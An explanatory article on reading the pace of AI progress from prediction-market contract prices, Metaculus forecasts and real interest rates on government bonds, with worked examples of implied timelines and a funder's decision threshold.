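# Prediction-market prices as signals of the pace of AI progress

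## How a market price becomes a forecast of AI progress

On a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. Until fairly recently, the platforms dealt mostly in politics and economic data. By late 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026), they also offered tens of thousands of markets on share prices, company data and other corporate events. Bets on artificial intelligence have grown quickly too. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* put the amount bet on the release of a single OpenAI model at nearly $10 million. Traders can bet on which company will have the top-ranked model on a given day, when a particular system will be released, or whether OpenAI will announce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, though each contract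 defines it differently).

If a price is a probability, then the prices of contracts with different deadlines give a distribution of arrival dates for an AI capability, known as a market-implied timeline. Governments, research funders and AI developers make plans that depend on such dates, and a public forecast backed by traders' money might serve them better than an informal guess. How far they should rely on it depends partly on how the market sets the price.

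### Event contracts and their prices

An event contract has a Yes side, which pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date, and a No side, which pays $1 if it doesn't. A written resolution rule determines which side pays. Since exactly one side pays, a Yes and a No together are always worth $1 at the end. So if one person will pay 66 cents for Yes and another will pay 34 cents for No, the platform can collect the dollar, give each buyer their side, and pay the dollar to the winner when the contract resolves.

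Neither has to hold until the deadline. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), a Brazilian guide to AI betting, describes a trader who buys Grok, xAI's model, at 9 cents in a market on the year's best AI, hoping for a strong launch. The trader sells at 30 cents once the news is out, so the profit doesn't depend on which model leads in December.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance buys Yes, expecting 40 cents back for every 30 spent. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% prefers No, which costs 70 cents and which they value at 80. Demand for Yes pushes the price up and demand for No pushes it down, until the two balance. Traders and journalists call this price the implied probability, and read 30 cents as 30%.

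A market price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, if each trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth (a standard model of a careful gambler, also called the Kelly rule). At price p, a trader with wealth w who believes the event has probability q wants w(q − p) / [p(1 − p)] Yes contracts, where a negative number means No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so these demands must sum to zero, which happens only when p is the wealth-weighted average belief. For example, a trader with $3,000 who believes the probability is 30% and another with $1,000 who believes it is 70% will trade 1,250 contracts at 40 cents, whereas a poll of the two would give an average of 50%.

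Real traders don't all bet like this, and a price can differ from the best available probability for other reasons, such as the cost of tying up money for years. But the model does explain why prices jump on news, which leads traders to revise q. Lance! reports that in May 2026, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI an 84% chance of listing its shares before Anthropic. Anthropic then moved ahead with its filing, and by 14 August the same market had Anthropic at 90% and OpenAI at 13%.

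Those two figures add up to 103%, which suggests that "the price" is not a single definite number. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered contracts on eight outcomes. For the leading range, $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, a Yes cost 68.3 cents and a No cost 37.3 cents. An offer to sell No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to an offer to buy Yes at 62.7 cents, so the gap between buyers and sellers was 5.6 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%, but also quoted 68% further down the page and 62.8% in its written summary. Buying Yes on all eight outcomes would have cost about $1.14 for a guaranteed payout of $1, whereas the eight midpoints added up to roughly 101%. The midpoint is the sensible figure to use, but it is a convention and becomes less reliable as the gap between buyers and sellers widens.

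### Real money, play money and no money

Journalists often call several different kinds of site "prediction markets". Kalshi and Polymarket take real money. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency and could not operate in the United States from 2022 until 2025, according to the Wikipedia summary in Omni's *Kristersson har gått om Andersson hos Polymarket*. Sport accounts for 63% of its trades, according to the same summary, and AI is a minor category.

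Manifold works in much the same way, but its traders stake play money, so they can win or lose little except reputation. Its markets can also be tiny. In April 2026, *When will the first general AI system be devised* had 23 traders.

Metaculus has no trading. Metaculus (2026) describes itself as a forecasting platform and public benefit corporation. Participants submit probabilities, or whole distributions over dates, and the site combines these into a consensus and scores people for accuracy, as Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) explains. Being rich doesn't give a participant's forecast more weight, which is the main structural difference from the wealth-weighted average above. The financial rewards for accuracy are also small. In the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their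 points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that FutureSearch, the startup whose AI came fifth, had earned more than that by betting on Kalshi, where a $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June.

A "40% chance" means something different on Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. On Kalshi, it is a price that someone could trade against for profit. On Manifold, it is also a price, but correcting it earns no money. On Metaculus, it is a summary of stated opinions.

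### From deadlines to a timeline

A single event contract gives only the chance that the event will happen by one date. A timeline requires several contracts on the same event with successive deadlines. Suppose contracts on some AI capability trade at 20 cents for arrival by the end of 2027, 35 cents by the end of 2028, 48 cents by the end of 2029 and 57 cents by the end of 2030.

| Deadline | Price | Chance of arrival since the previous deadline | The same, given no arrival before |
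|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 20¢ | 20% | 20% |
| End of 2028 | 35¢ | 15% | 19% |
| End of 2029 | 48¢ | 13% | 20% |
| End of 2030 | 57¢ | 9% | 17% |

The third column is each year's price minus the previous year's. A trader can bet on 2028 alone by buying Yes on 2028 at 35 cents and No on 2027 at 80 cents. The pair costs $1.15 and pays $2 if the capability arrives during 2028 and $1 otherwise, which amounts to a 15-cent bet on that year. The last column divides the difference by the chance that the capability had not arrived by the start of the year. For 2028 that is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 19%. This conditional rate is usually more useful for judging whether traders expect progress to speed up, because the third column shrinks partly as a result of the probability already assigned to earlier years. Here the rate stays close to one in five and then dips a little.

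The median is the date by which arrival has a 50% chance. The prices imply a 48% chance by the end of 2029 and a 57% chance by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. If the probability rises evenly over that year, it reaches 50% two ninths of the way through, in late March.

The ladder has no contract beyond 2030, which leaves a 43% probability that arrival comes later or never. So the prices don't determine the average arrival date or the upper quartile (the date by which arrival has a 75% chance). If the 17% annual rate for 2030 continued, the upper quartile would fall in late 2033. At half that rate, it would fall around the end of 2036. Any full market-implied timeline depends on an assumption, stated or not, about the rate after the last contract.

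Traders keep prices consistent across contracts that differ only in their deadlines. An event is at least as likely to happen by a later deadline as by an earlier one, so the later contract should not be cheaper. If the 2028 contract fell to 33 cents while the 2027 contract stood at 35, a trader could buy Yes on 2028 and No on 2027 for a total of 98 cents and collect at least $1 whatever happened. On thinly traded contracts such gaps can last a while, because fees and the bid-ask spread use up the two-cent profit.

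However good the market is, the fixed-deadline prices in a ladder drift down as time passes without an arrival. Suppose 2027 ends with no arrival and nobody has revised their view of the later years. The 2028 contract would then trade at 19 cents, the 2029 contract at 35 and the 2030 contract at 46. A journalist could accurately report that the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 had almost halved, and the median would have moved past 2030, though only a year had passed. Comparisons over time should therefore use the conditional rates.

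Real markets cover only a few dates. The nearest thing to an AGI timeline on a real-money market is a Kalshi contract. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* displayed its prices as 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, which is a narrower event than the title suggests. The prices imply a 13% chance of an announcement in 2027 if there has been none before then. If there is still none by the end of 2027, the chance over the next two years is 24%, which is again about 13% a year. By June, Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* showed slightly higher prices of 28.8% for before 2028 and 46% for before 2030. Neither set of prices reaches 50%, so neither gives a median date, but extending the April rate puts the median in the autumn of 2030.

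Ladders on product releases run over days instead of years. On 14 August 2026, Kalshi traders gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro a 1% chance of release before 16 August, 6% before 21 August and 27% before the end of the month, with nearly $490,000 traded, according to Lance!

### AI contracts trading in late 2026

The most actively traded contract in the table below is on which company will have the best AI on 31 December 2026. Kalshi settles it using LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by votes from people who compare two anonymous answers. Polymarket runs a monthly version. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), a report from Taipei, showed Google far ahead for the end of October, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%.

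Contracts that track capability more directly attract much less money. Struct's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* covers a bet on whether any model will reach 1550 points on the same leaderboard by the end of the year. That bet had attracted 182 traders by June. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* listed the 1550-point contract's price in April, along with prices of 26 cents for 1600 points and 12 cents for 1650. These contracts vary by score instead of date.

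| Contract | Platform | Price | Total volume | Date (2026) | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude is the best AI on 31 December 2026 | Kalshi | 66.2% | $8.72 million, all candidates | 14 August | Lance! |
| Google has the best model at the end of October 2026 | Polymarket | 70% | Not reported | 13 October | 吳 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi | 15% | $809,530, all deadlines | Price April, volume June | Solflare |
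| Anthropic releases its Mythos model to the public before 2027 | Kalshi | 17% | About $1.9 million, all deadlines | 14 August | Lance! |
| Any model scores 1550 on the Arena leaderboard by 31 December 2026 | Polymarket | 54% | $26,463 | Price April, volume June | Orrery, Struct |
| Anthropic lists at a value of $1.50–1.75 trillion | Polymarket | 65.5% | $319,365, all eight outcomes | 4 November | Polymarket |

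The AGI price is the oldest in the table. It predates a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that he believes the company has reached AGI with GPT-6 Astra, which Zero Hedge's *OpenAI President Declares The "AGI Era" Has Officially Begun* relayed from Axios. Whether such a remark counts as an announcement depends on the resolution rule. A trader who thought it did would almost certainly have bid the contract above 15 cents.

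Volume is also easy to misread. It counts every trade since the market opened, so the same dollar can be counted many times, and it doesn't measure liquidity, which is how much money can trade before the price moves by a given amount. Polymarket has its own contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026. In June, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* listed $78,000 of volume on it from 504 traders, but only $9,139 of liquidity. Money is also split between near-duplicate contracts. Besides the valuation contract in the table, Polymarket had one on Anthropic's closing market value, with about $3 million traded by 28 October, and another on the timing of the listing, with $6 million, as The Korea Times reported. Far more money has therefore been traded on Anthropic's share sale than on whether anyone will announce AGI this year.

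The AGI dates on Metaculus are not market prices, so they are given here rather than in the table. In 2026 (the exact day is uncertain), Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system, a less demanding standard, with a middle half from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For the first general AI system, the median was 8 November 2030, with a middle half from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. In August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032 and the upper quartile was December 2041. Between the two readings, the upper quartile moved about five years earlier, while the lower quartile moved four months later.

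Forecasters on Metaculus give a whole distribution, so the upper quartile can be read directly, without the guesswork that a ladder of contracts requires. The Metaculus median of November 2030 is close to the date obtained by extending the Kalshi ladder. This agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the Kalshi contract depends on an OpenAI announcement, while the Metaculus question requires, among other tests, that a system pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio.

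Manifold copies the Metaculus question and its criteria, but in April 2026 it gave 2036, more than five years later than Metaculus. Most of that gap may arise because Manifold reports the expected value, an average that a long tail of late dates pulls well past the median.

### Four uses of a price

What a decision-maker needs from these numbers varies a great deal with what they mean to do with them.

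The most cautious way to use a market price is as one input among several. A ministry planning for AI would compare the price with expert surveys, benchmark trends and the views of its own staff, and could overrule it. Investors already use prices this way. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, told The Korea Times that prediction markets were becoming an integral part of how many investors approach risk and speculation. A bad price does limited harm if somebody looks at the other evidence.

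A price trigger goes further by committing someone in advance to take an action when a price crosses a stated level. A funder might promise to release a reserve for safety research once the "by end of 2028" contract in the invented ladder passes 40 cents. The appeal is that nobody can put off the decision once the price crosses that level. But the funder has to settle every detail in advance, including which contract to use, how to read its price and how long the price must hold. In Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation, a 65% trigger would have fired if it used the midpoint but not if it used the highest bid. Fixed-deadline prices also drift down when nothing happens, so a trigger that never fires may only show that time has passed.

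Conditional contracts can also help to choose between policies. Trades count only if a named condition is met, and are refunded otherwise. For example, one contract could cover a dangerous capability arriving by the end of 2028 if a licensing law passes, and another the same event if it doesn't. Prices of 30 and 42 cents would suggest that the risk is 12 percentage points lower if the law passes, though not necessarily because of the law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* values such questions because they are directly relevant to policy, and says there are few of them because refunds are a nuisance to administer and sports betting brings in more customers. The post considers it more promising to put conditional questions to AI forecasting systems, which need no refunds. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before the post,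 the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

The most ambitious use of a market price is as a policy target. A regulator might decide that the chance of a severe AI-enabled cyberattack within two years should stay below 5%, then tighten the rules on releasing models whenever the contract trades above 5 cents and relax them when it trades well below. Unlike a trigger, which fires once, a target requires the regulator to keep adjusting the rules. Traders know this, so they must forecast both the risk of an attack and the regulator's response, and a price of 5 cents may mean only that they expect the regulator to keep the risk near its target.

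## The case for letting market timelines guide policy and funding

The idea of guiding public decisions by betting odds is much older than AI contracts, and its best-known advocate is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions reward researchers for being popular instead of being right. He thought the damage was worst when a scientific question mattered for public policy. In such cases, he argued, journalists seek out the scientists most prone to exaggeration, advocates on each side accuse the other of self-interest, and the public never learns what the relevant experts honestly believe. He expected the problem to grow as technological change sped up.

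Hanson's remedy, "idea futures", was a set of betting markets on disputed scientific questions. Newspapers would print the odds, and officials would treat them as the current expert consensus. He gave the example of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles, who bet against the bookmaker William Hill. William Hill took its odds from the British weather service, and by Hanson's account Corbyn had won 80% of his bets over six months. William Hill adjusted its odds, and Hanson asked why British agricultural policy shouldn't use the adjusted odds instead of the official forecasts.

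### Hanson's proposals

Hanson also wanted funders to spend money through these markets by paying for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by its current holdings. The program loses money only to traders who move the price towards the eventual answer, so the subsidy in effect rewards them for finding that answer.

In his invented example, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino and spends millions on subsidies of this kind. The market price implies a 5% chance that the mass is above 0.1 electronvolts. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on a three-year experiment and concludes that the chance is at most 0.1%. It keeps the result secret and bets against a high mass, which pushes the price from 4% to 2.5%. Then it publishes, convinces most other physicists, and starts selling its contracts once the price has dropped to 0.7%.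 The laboratory makes $400,000, more than the experiment cost. The foundation chose the question without having to choose the researchers or their method. A funder could do the same for AI by subsidising contracts on a capability. Evaluators could then recover the cost of their tests by trading on the results.

Some of the questions Hanson had in mind would take decades to settle, and a trader who ties up cash for that long gives up years of investment returns. He proposed letting people bet with shares of stock instead. A bank would split a share into two claims, one that pays the share if the answer is yes and one that pays it if the answer is no. The winner would collect an asset that had been earning a normal return. This matters for AI timelines, where a contract may run for five or ten years.

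Hanson's later *Futarchy* went much further, proposing that voters choose a country's goals and traders choose the means. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from GDP and adding health, leisure or inequality. Conditional contracts would then estimate welfare with and without a proposed policy, which would become law if the market clearly favoured it. (Whether such prices can show that a policy would improve welfare is a difficult question.) The argument depends on three claims: that governments often adopt bad policies because they ignore people who know better, that a nation's welfare can be measured after the fact, and that markets are unusually good at collecting information.

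To support the last claim, Hanson pointed out that racetrack odds predict better than racetrack experts, and that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts. He conceded that prices can be biased on long shots when trading is expensive, and that long-term prices may swing too much. He was also fairly cautious about adoption. In BBC Focus (2009), he asked for legal permission to run trials, such as one on whether a firm should fire its chief executive.

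Using market-implied timelines is a more modest proposal than futarchy, because traders only forecast when a capability will arrive, and policymakers and funders decide how to respond.

### The economists' statement

Hanson's general view of markets had respectable support by the late 2000s. *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 2007) argued that using these markets as forecasting tools could substantially improve decisions. Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman. A shorter version with 22 authors, including Hanson, followed in *Science* as *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues, 2008).

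They reasoned that information about most events is scattered across many people, and that a market gives each of them a reason to contribute what they know. Their main evidence came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by academics, over four US presidential elections. In the last week before the vote, the market's forecasts of vote share missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 points for the final Gallup poll. The market's average error 150 days out was 5 points. They also listed companies, including Google, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, that ran markets for their own staff on questions such as whether a drug would succeed or when a product would launch.

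This is decent evidence for markets on elections and company plans. But 150 days is much shorter than the horizon of a contract on AGI by 2030, and elections, unlike AGI, have a fixed date and a clear count.

Arrow and colleagues asked US regulators to permit small experimental markets run by universities, government agencies and firms, with each person's deposits capped at perhaps $2,000 a year and no contracts on sports. By January 2026, however, monthly trading on prediction markets had passed $20 billion, up from $1.2 billion about a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm TRM Labs in The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume is on sports, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), a review by the creator of Google's current internal market.

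### Why a price might beat an expert's opinion

An expert who wrongly tells a reporter that AGI is two years away loses very little, while a trader who bets on it loses the stake. Hanson argues that people who know they aren't experts will stay out of the market, and people who wrongly think they are will lose money until they leave. Anyone who spots an error in the price can earn money by correcting it.

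A few companies hold much of the best information about AI. Their employees see the results of training runs months before the public does. The companies may have good reasons not to publish those results, but employees who trade on them move the price, and so do friends who trade on a hint. Asterisk noted that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, so this already happens to some extent. Scott Alexander, a blogger and long-time advocate of these markets, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column of January 2026 that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want an accurate forecast.

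The argument is strongest for the near future. An employee may well know when the next model will ship, but probably has no comparable inside information about 2030. Insiders also don't always move the price much. CNA's *The odds racket in prediction markets* reports that the market on whether Ayatollah Khamenei would be out as Iran's leader by the end of March stood at 27% hours before a US-Israeli operation killed him on 28 February.

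Prediction markets are also attractive because they respond quickly to news. A trader can act on it immediately, without waiting for a committee to meet or a survey to go out, and anyone watching the price sees the change within hours.

Advocates also value a public number that interested parties can't easily push up or down. Hanson illustrated this with an invented food company that wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly. It usually pays for competing studies to confuse the public. If there were a market on the question, it would also have to move the odds. It could spend its own money, with no obvious limit on the cost, while employees who knew it was bluffing quietly bet against it. Or it could try to persuade professional speculators, who would ask researchers which laboratories tend to find what their funders want. In Hanson's story, the company gives up and starts work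 on safer peanut butter. The story assumes that other traders have plenty of money to bet against the company, and the cost of moving a real AI price depends on how much money traders would bet against the move.

### A gauge for the pace of AI

Governments have few good ways to find out how quickly AI is advancing. Large expert surveys are one, but they are infrequent. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the think tank RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), described a 2023 survey as the most recent large one. That survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. An official who relied on these surveys would have learned of the whole shift at once, and then had no update for over two years.

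Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, even annual assessments will be too slow. They want monitoring "closer to quantitative finance than traditional technology forecasting", with several indicators tracked in real time. They don't propose market prices as the main indicator, and in advising planners they are more sceptical of precise forecasts than Hanson is. Still, a price that changes daily suits this kind of monitoring better than a survey does.

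They also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. AI developers know more than anyone about their own systems, but they have a stake in what people believe about those systems. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 from its share offering and related private sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A company selling shares on that scale benefits if investors expect rapid progress, though it may prefer legislators to expect slower progress.

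Measuring the pace of AI progress became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Companies need to know how fast AI is advancing to control its pace, and outsiders need their own measure to check that companies have slowed down. One possible measure is the prices of contracts on whether an AI milestone will arrive by successive dates. If the implied yearly chance of arrival, given no earlier arrival, rose from 20% to 30%, traders would be expecting faster progress. A fall after companies announced a slowdown would suggest that traders believed the announcement.

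### A funder's decision

Suppose a foundation is considering a $10 million safety programme that will be worth $40 million if AGI arrives before 2031 and nothing otherwise. If the chance of arrival by then is p, the programme's expected net value in millions of dollars is 40p − 10. This is zero when p is 25%, so the foundation should fund the programme only if p is higher than that.

A price of 20% implies an expected loss of $2 million, and a price of 35% implies an expected gain of $4 million. The table shows the effect of a price that is ten percentage points away from the true probability.

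| Price | Net value if the price is right | If the true chance is ten points lower | If the true chance is ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$2m | −$6m | +$2m |
| 30% | +$2m | −$2m | +$6m |
| 35% | +$4m | $0 | +$8m |

If the market price implies a 20% chance, the foundation declines. If the true chance is 30%, it has turned down a programme with an expected value $2 million above its cost. If the price implies 30%, the foundation goes ahead, and if the true chance is 20%, it has an expected loss of $2 million. If the price implies 35% and the true chance is ten points lower, the programme is expected only to break even.

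The cost of a wrong decision is $40 million times the distance between the true chance and 25%. So a ten-point error in the price costs this foundation at most $4 million, and nothing if the price and the true chance are on the same side of 25%.

We can also calculate how much an accurate market would be worth to the foundation. Suppose the foundation currently puts the chance at 30%, because it thinks an accurate price would be 20% with probability one-third and 35% with probability two-thirds. Without a market, it funds the programme and expects to gain $2 million. With one, it declines if the price is 20% and expects to gain $4 million if the price is 35%, for an average of about $2.67 million. The market is therefore worth about $670,000, the most the foundation should spend subsidising it for this decision alone. If the two possible prices were 28% and 35%, the market would be worth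 nothing to the foundation, because it would fund the programme either way.

Actual prices in 2026 were far from this threshold. The Kalshi contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 44% in April, and the Metaculus median for AGI was November 2030. If the foundation accepted either as a rough guide, it would go ahead, and an error of ten points wouldn't change that decision. The larger worry is that an announcement by OpenAI may not be the event that makes the programme valuable.

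Waiting for better evidence also has a cost. If a year's delay reduced the programme's payoff from $40 million to $30 million, the break-even chance would rise from 25% to 33%. If the true chance were 30%, starting now would gain $2 million on average, while starting a year later would lose $1 million. Early forecasts are most useful for programmes that take years to produce results.

Not all spending depends on timelines in this way. Sarma and colleagues suggest that investment in innovation should continue regardless of when AGI is expected, and that help for workers can respond to changes in the labour market as they appear. They would base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do and whether those capabilities change existing risks. On this view, a market-implied timeline is useful mainly for safety work that has to start before the relevant capability exists.

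### How prices responded to a policy shock

In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American firm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Microsoft, which have military contracts and supply much of its computing power.

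Anthropic had no public share price at the time, so Alexander turned to prediction markets in a later edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On Ventuals, a contract that tracks the company's expected value at its listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion after a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

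Alexander concluded that traders expected the designation to do little harm. He noted that markets gave it only a 28% chance of standing. Anthropic read the law as requiring contractors only to stop using its products in their military work, even if the designation stood, and Alexander estimated that this would cost the company around a tenth of its business. The publicity had also helped take its Claude app from 120th place on the App Store in January to first. Alexander hadn't expected the markets to react so mildly, but he found the prices more or less persuasive.

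This is a good example of what advocates want from a market. Within days, anyone could see an estimate of how much a government decision had hurt an AI company, while the company and the Pentagon disagreed about what the decision meant. Alexander summarized the Ventuals price as "no effect", but that is too strong for Polymarket, where the contract regained only half of its 14-point fall.

The level of the price was much less reliable than its reaction to the news. Anthropic listed in November at about $1.1 trillion on its existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. That is two to nearly three times the Ventuals figure. The listing shows that the designation didn't destroy the company. We can't tell from it whether the effect was small, because nobody knows what Anthropic would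 have been worth without the designation.

A company's value is also a noisy gauge of AI progress. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell by 6.4% on 5 November. The pace of AI research probably did not change much in those five weeks.

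### Who has used these prices

No government, funder or AI developer appears to have publicly tied a decision to the price of a prediction-market contract on AI, but several have experimented with prediction markets. The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded work on a "Policy Analysis Market" about the Middle East in the early 2000s, and Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have all tried internal markets. Asterisk's reviewer considers all the internal trials small.

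The same reviewer counted dozens of public markets on AI, with about $25 million traded, and judged them "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision". Most are about which company will have the top model on a given date, often within the week. The reviewer runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets, but is also a self-described prediction market optimist.

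Better questions might not be enough to attract decision-makers. In 2021, Kalshi launched weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind of markets experts had recommended. They averaged only $8,000 each, and no hospital system or public health body seems to have adopted them. Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but the reviewer, its former chief technology officer, says they have had "minimal institutional impact". The clearest users of public markets are energy traders and shipping companies, which followed the odds on the 2026 Iran war.

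Alexander asked in his January column why large and apparently accurate markets hadn't changed society more. He suggested, among other explanations, that a State Department official might alter plans only slightly if the chance of Khamenei's removal were 40% instead of 20%. The foundation's decision above gives a reason to expect this, because a change in probability matters only to someone whose threshold for acting lies between the two figures, and most officials have never worked out a threshold.

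The closest match to the foundation's calculation is a set of forecasts FutureSearch published for a donor choosing between AI safety projects in 2026. For each project, it estimated the chance of a stated result at several levels of funding, including none. Typical results included two official documents citing a group's new work by the end of 2028, or ten members of Congress signing a letter. These forecasts come from AI forecasters instead of traders, and they estimate the effect of a grant, so the donor would still need a separate forecast of when AGI will arrive.

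## The case for reading AI timelines from bond yields instead

The public AI contracts one reviewer counted in 2026 had attracted about $25 million in trades. US government debt has a market value of about $32 trillion (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*). Banks, pension funds and foreign governments trade it every day, and some of it doesn't mature for 30 years. If these investors expected AI to transform the economy, their expectations should already affect bond prices.

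Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They consider two extreme outcomes, in which AI either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. If people save less, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract lenders, so either prospect should raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

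### The formula for the real rate

Suppose someone can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real rate r. Spending it brings a benefit of u′(C₀), the value of a little extra consumption at today's standard of living. Lending it brings 1 + r dollars next year, each worth u′(C₁). But the lender survives the year only with probability 1 − δ, and also discounts next year's benefits at an impatience rate ρ. In equilibrium the two options must be equally good on average:

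u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × [(1 − δ) / (1 + ρ)] × E[u′(C₁)]

Economists call this the Euler equation. An extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, so suppose that a 1% rise in consumption lowers its value by about γ%, where γ is the person's risk aversion. If consumption grows at a known rate g, the equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

which for small rates is close to r = ρ + γg + δ.

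Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate. An extra dollar is worth much more in a bad year than in a good one, so people save as a precaution. If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve with variance v, the full formula is

r = ρ + γg + δ − γ²v/2

where g is now expected growth. (Chow and colleagues write σ for γ in the post and for 1/γ in the paper.)

With impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 10% gives 11%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction adds two points to any of these. The deduction for uncertainty is usually tiny. It is 0.02 points if growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, which isn't absurd for an economy that might either grow explosively or collapse, the deduction is 2 points, enough to cancel out what the extinction risk adds.

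The argument about growth works only if growth makes an extra dollar less valuable, and Chow and colleagues describe cases where it might not. People who care only about keeping up with their neighbours gain nothing when everyone gets richer together. New goods could also keep money valuable. If AI leads to a drug in 2040 that adds decades of healthy life, people may want to save for it no matter how rich they expect to be. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" isn't really one thing.

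The gains might also go to a small minority, in which case everyone else would keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that the minority's wealth would then mostly determine bond prices, and that AI couldn't raise growth to 30% without benefiting most of the economy. Later work disputes the first argument's assumption that the people who get rich from AI set the price of safe bonds.

### Two readings of low rates

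The best data come from inflation-linked bonds. Their payments rise with prices, so their yields measure real interest rates fairly directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on these bonds tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But the bonds are fairly new and the periods overlap heavily, so there are only a few independent observations.

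A larger test used surveys of professional forecasters from a dataset covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1. Rates moved in the predicted direction, but a risk aversion of 1 may be too high. With a risk aversion of 0.5, growth of 10% would give a real rate of 6% instead of 11%. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates.

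There is much less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals, who seem to invest less when they expect to die sooner. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the claim that fear of death discourages saving, but it doesn't show how much a shared fear of extinction would move the Treasury market.

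At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real yield was 1.6%. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues used the historical relationship between real yields and growth to convert the US ten-year real yield, also 1.6%, into growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, but warned that this took the data "far too seriously".

Chow and colleagues offered two readings of bond yields. Either investors are well informed and transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly wrong. In the second case, philanthropists should borrow cheaply to fund AI safety work now, and traders should bet that long-term yields will rise. If yields rose from 3% to 4%, a 30-year bond with a single payment at maturity would lose about a quarter of its price. Chow and colleagues estimated that traders could earn $1 trillion or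 more in the Treasury market alone.

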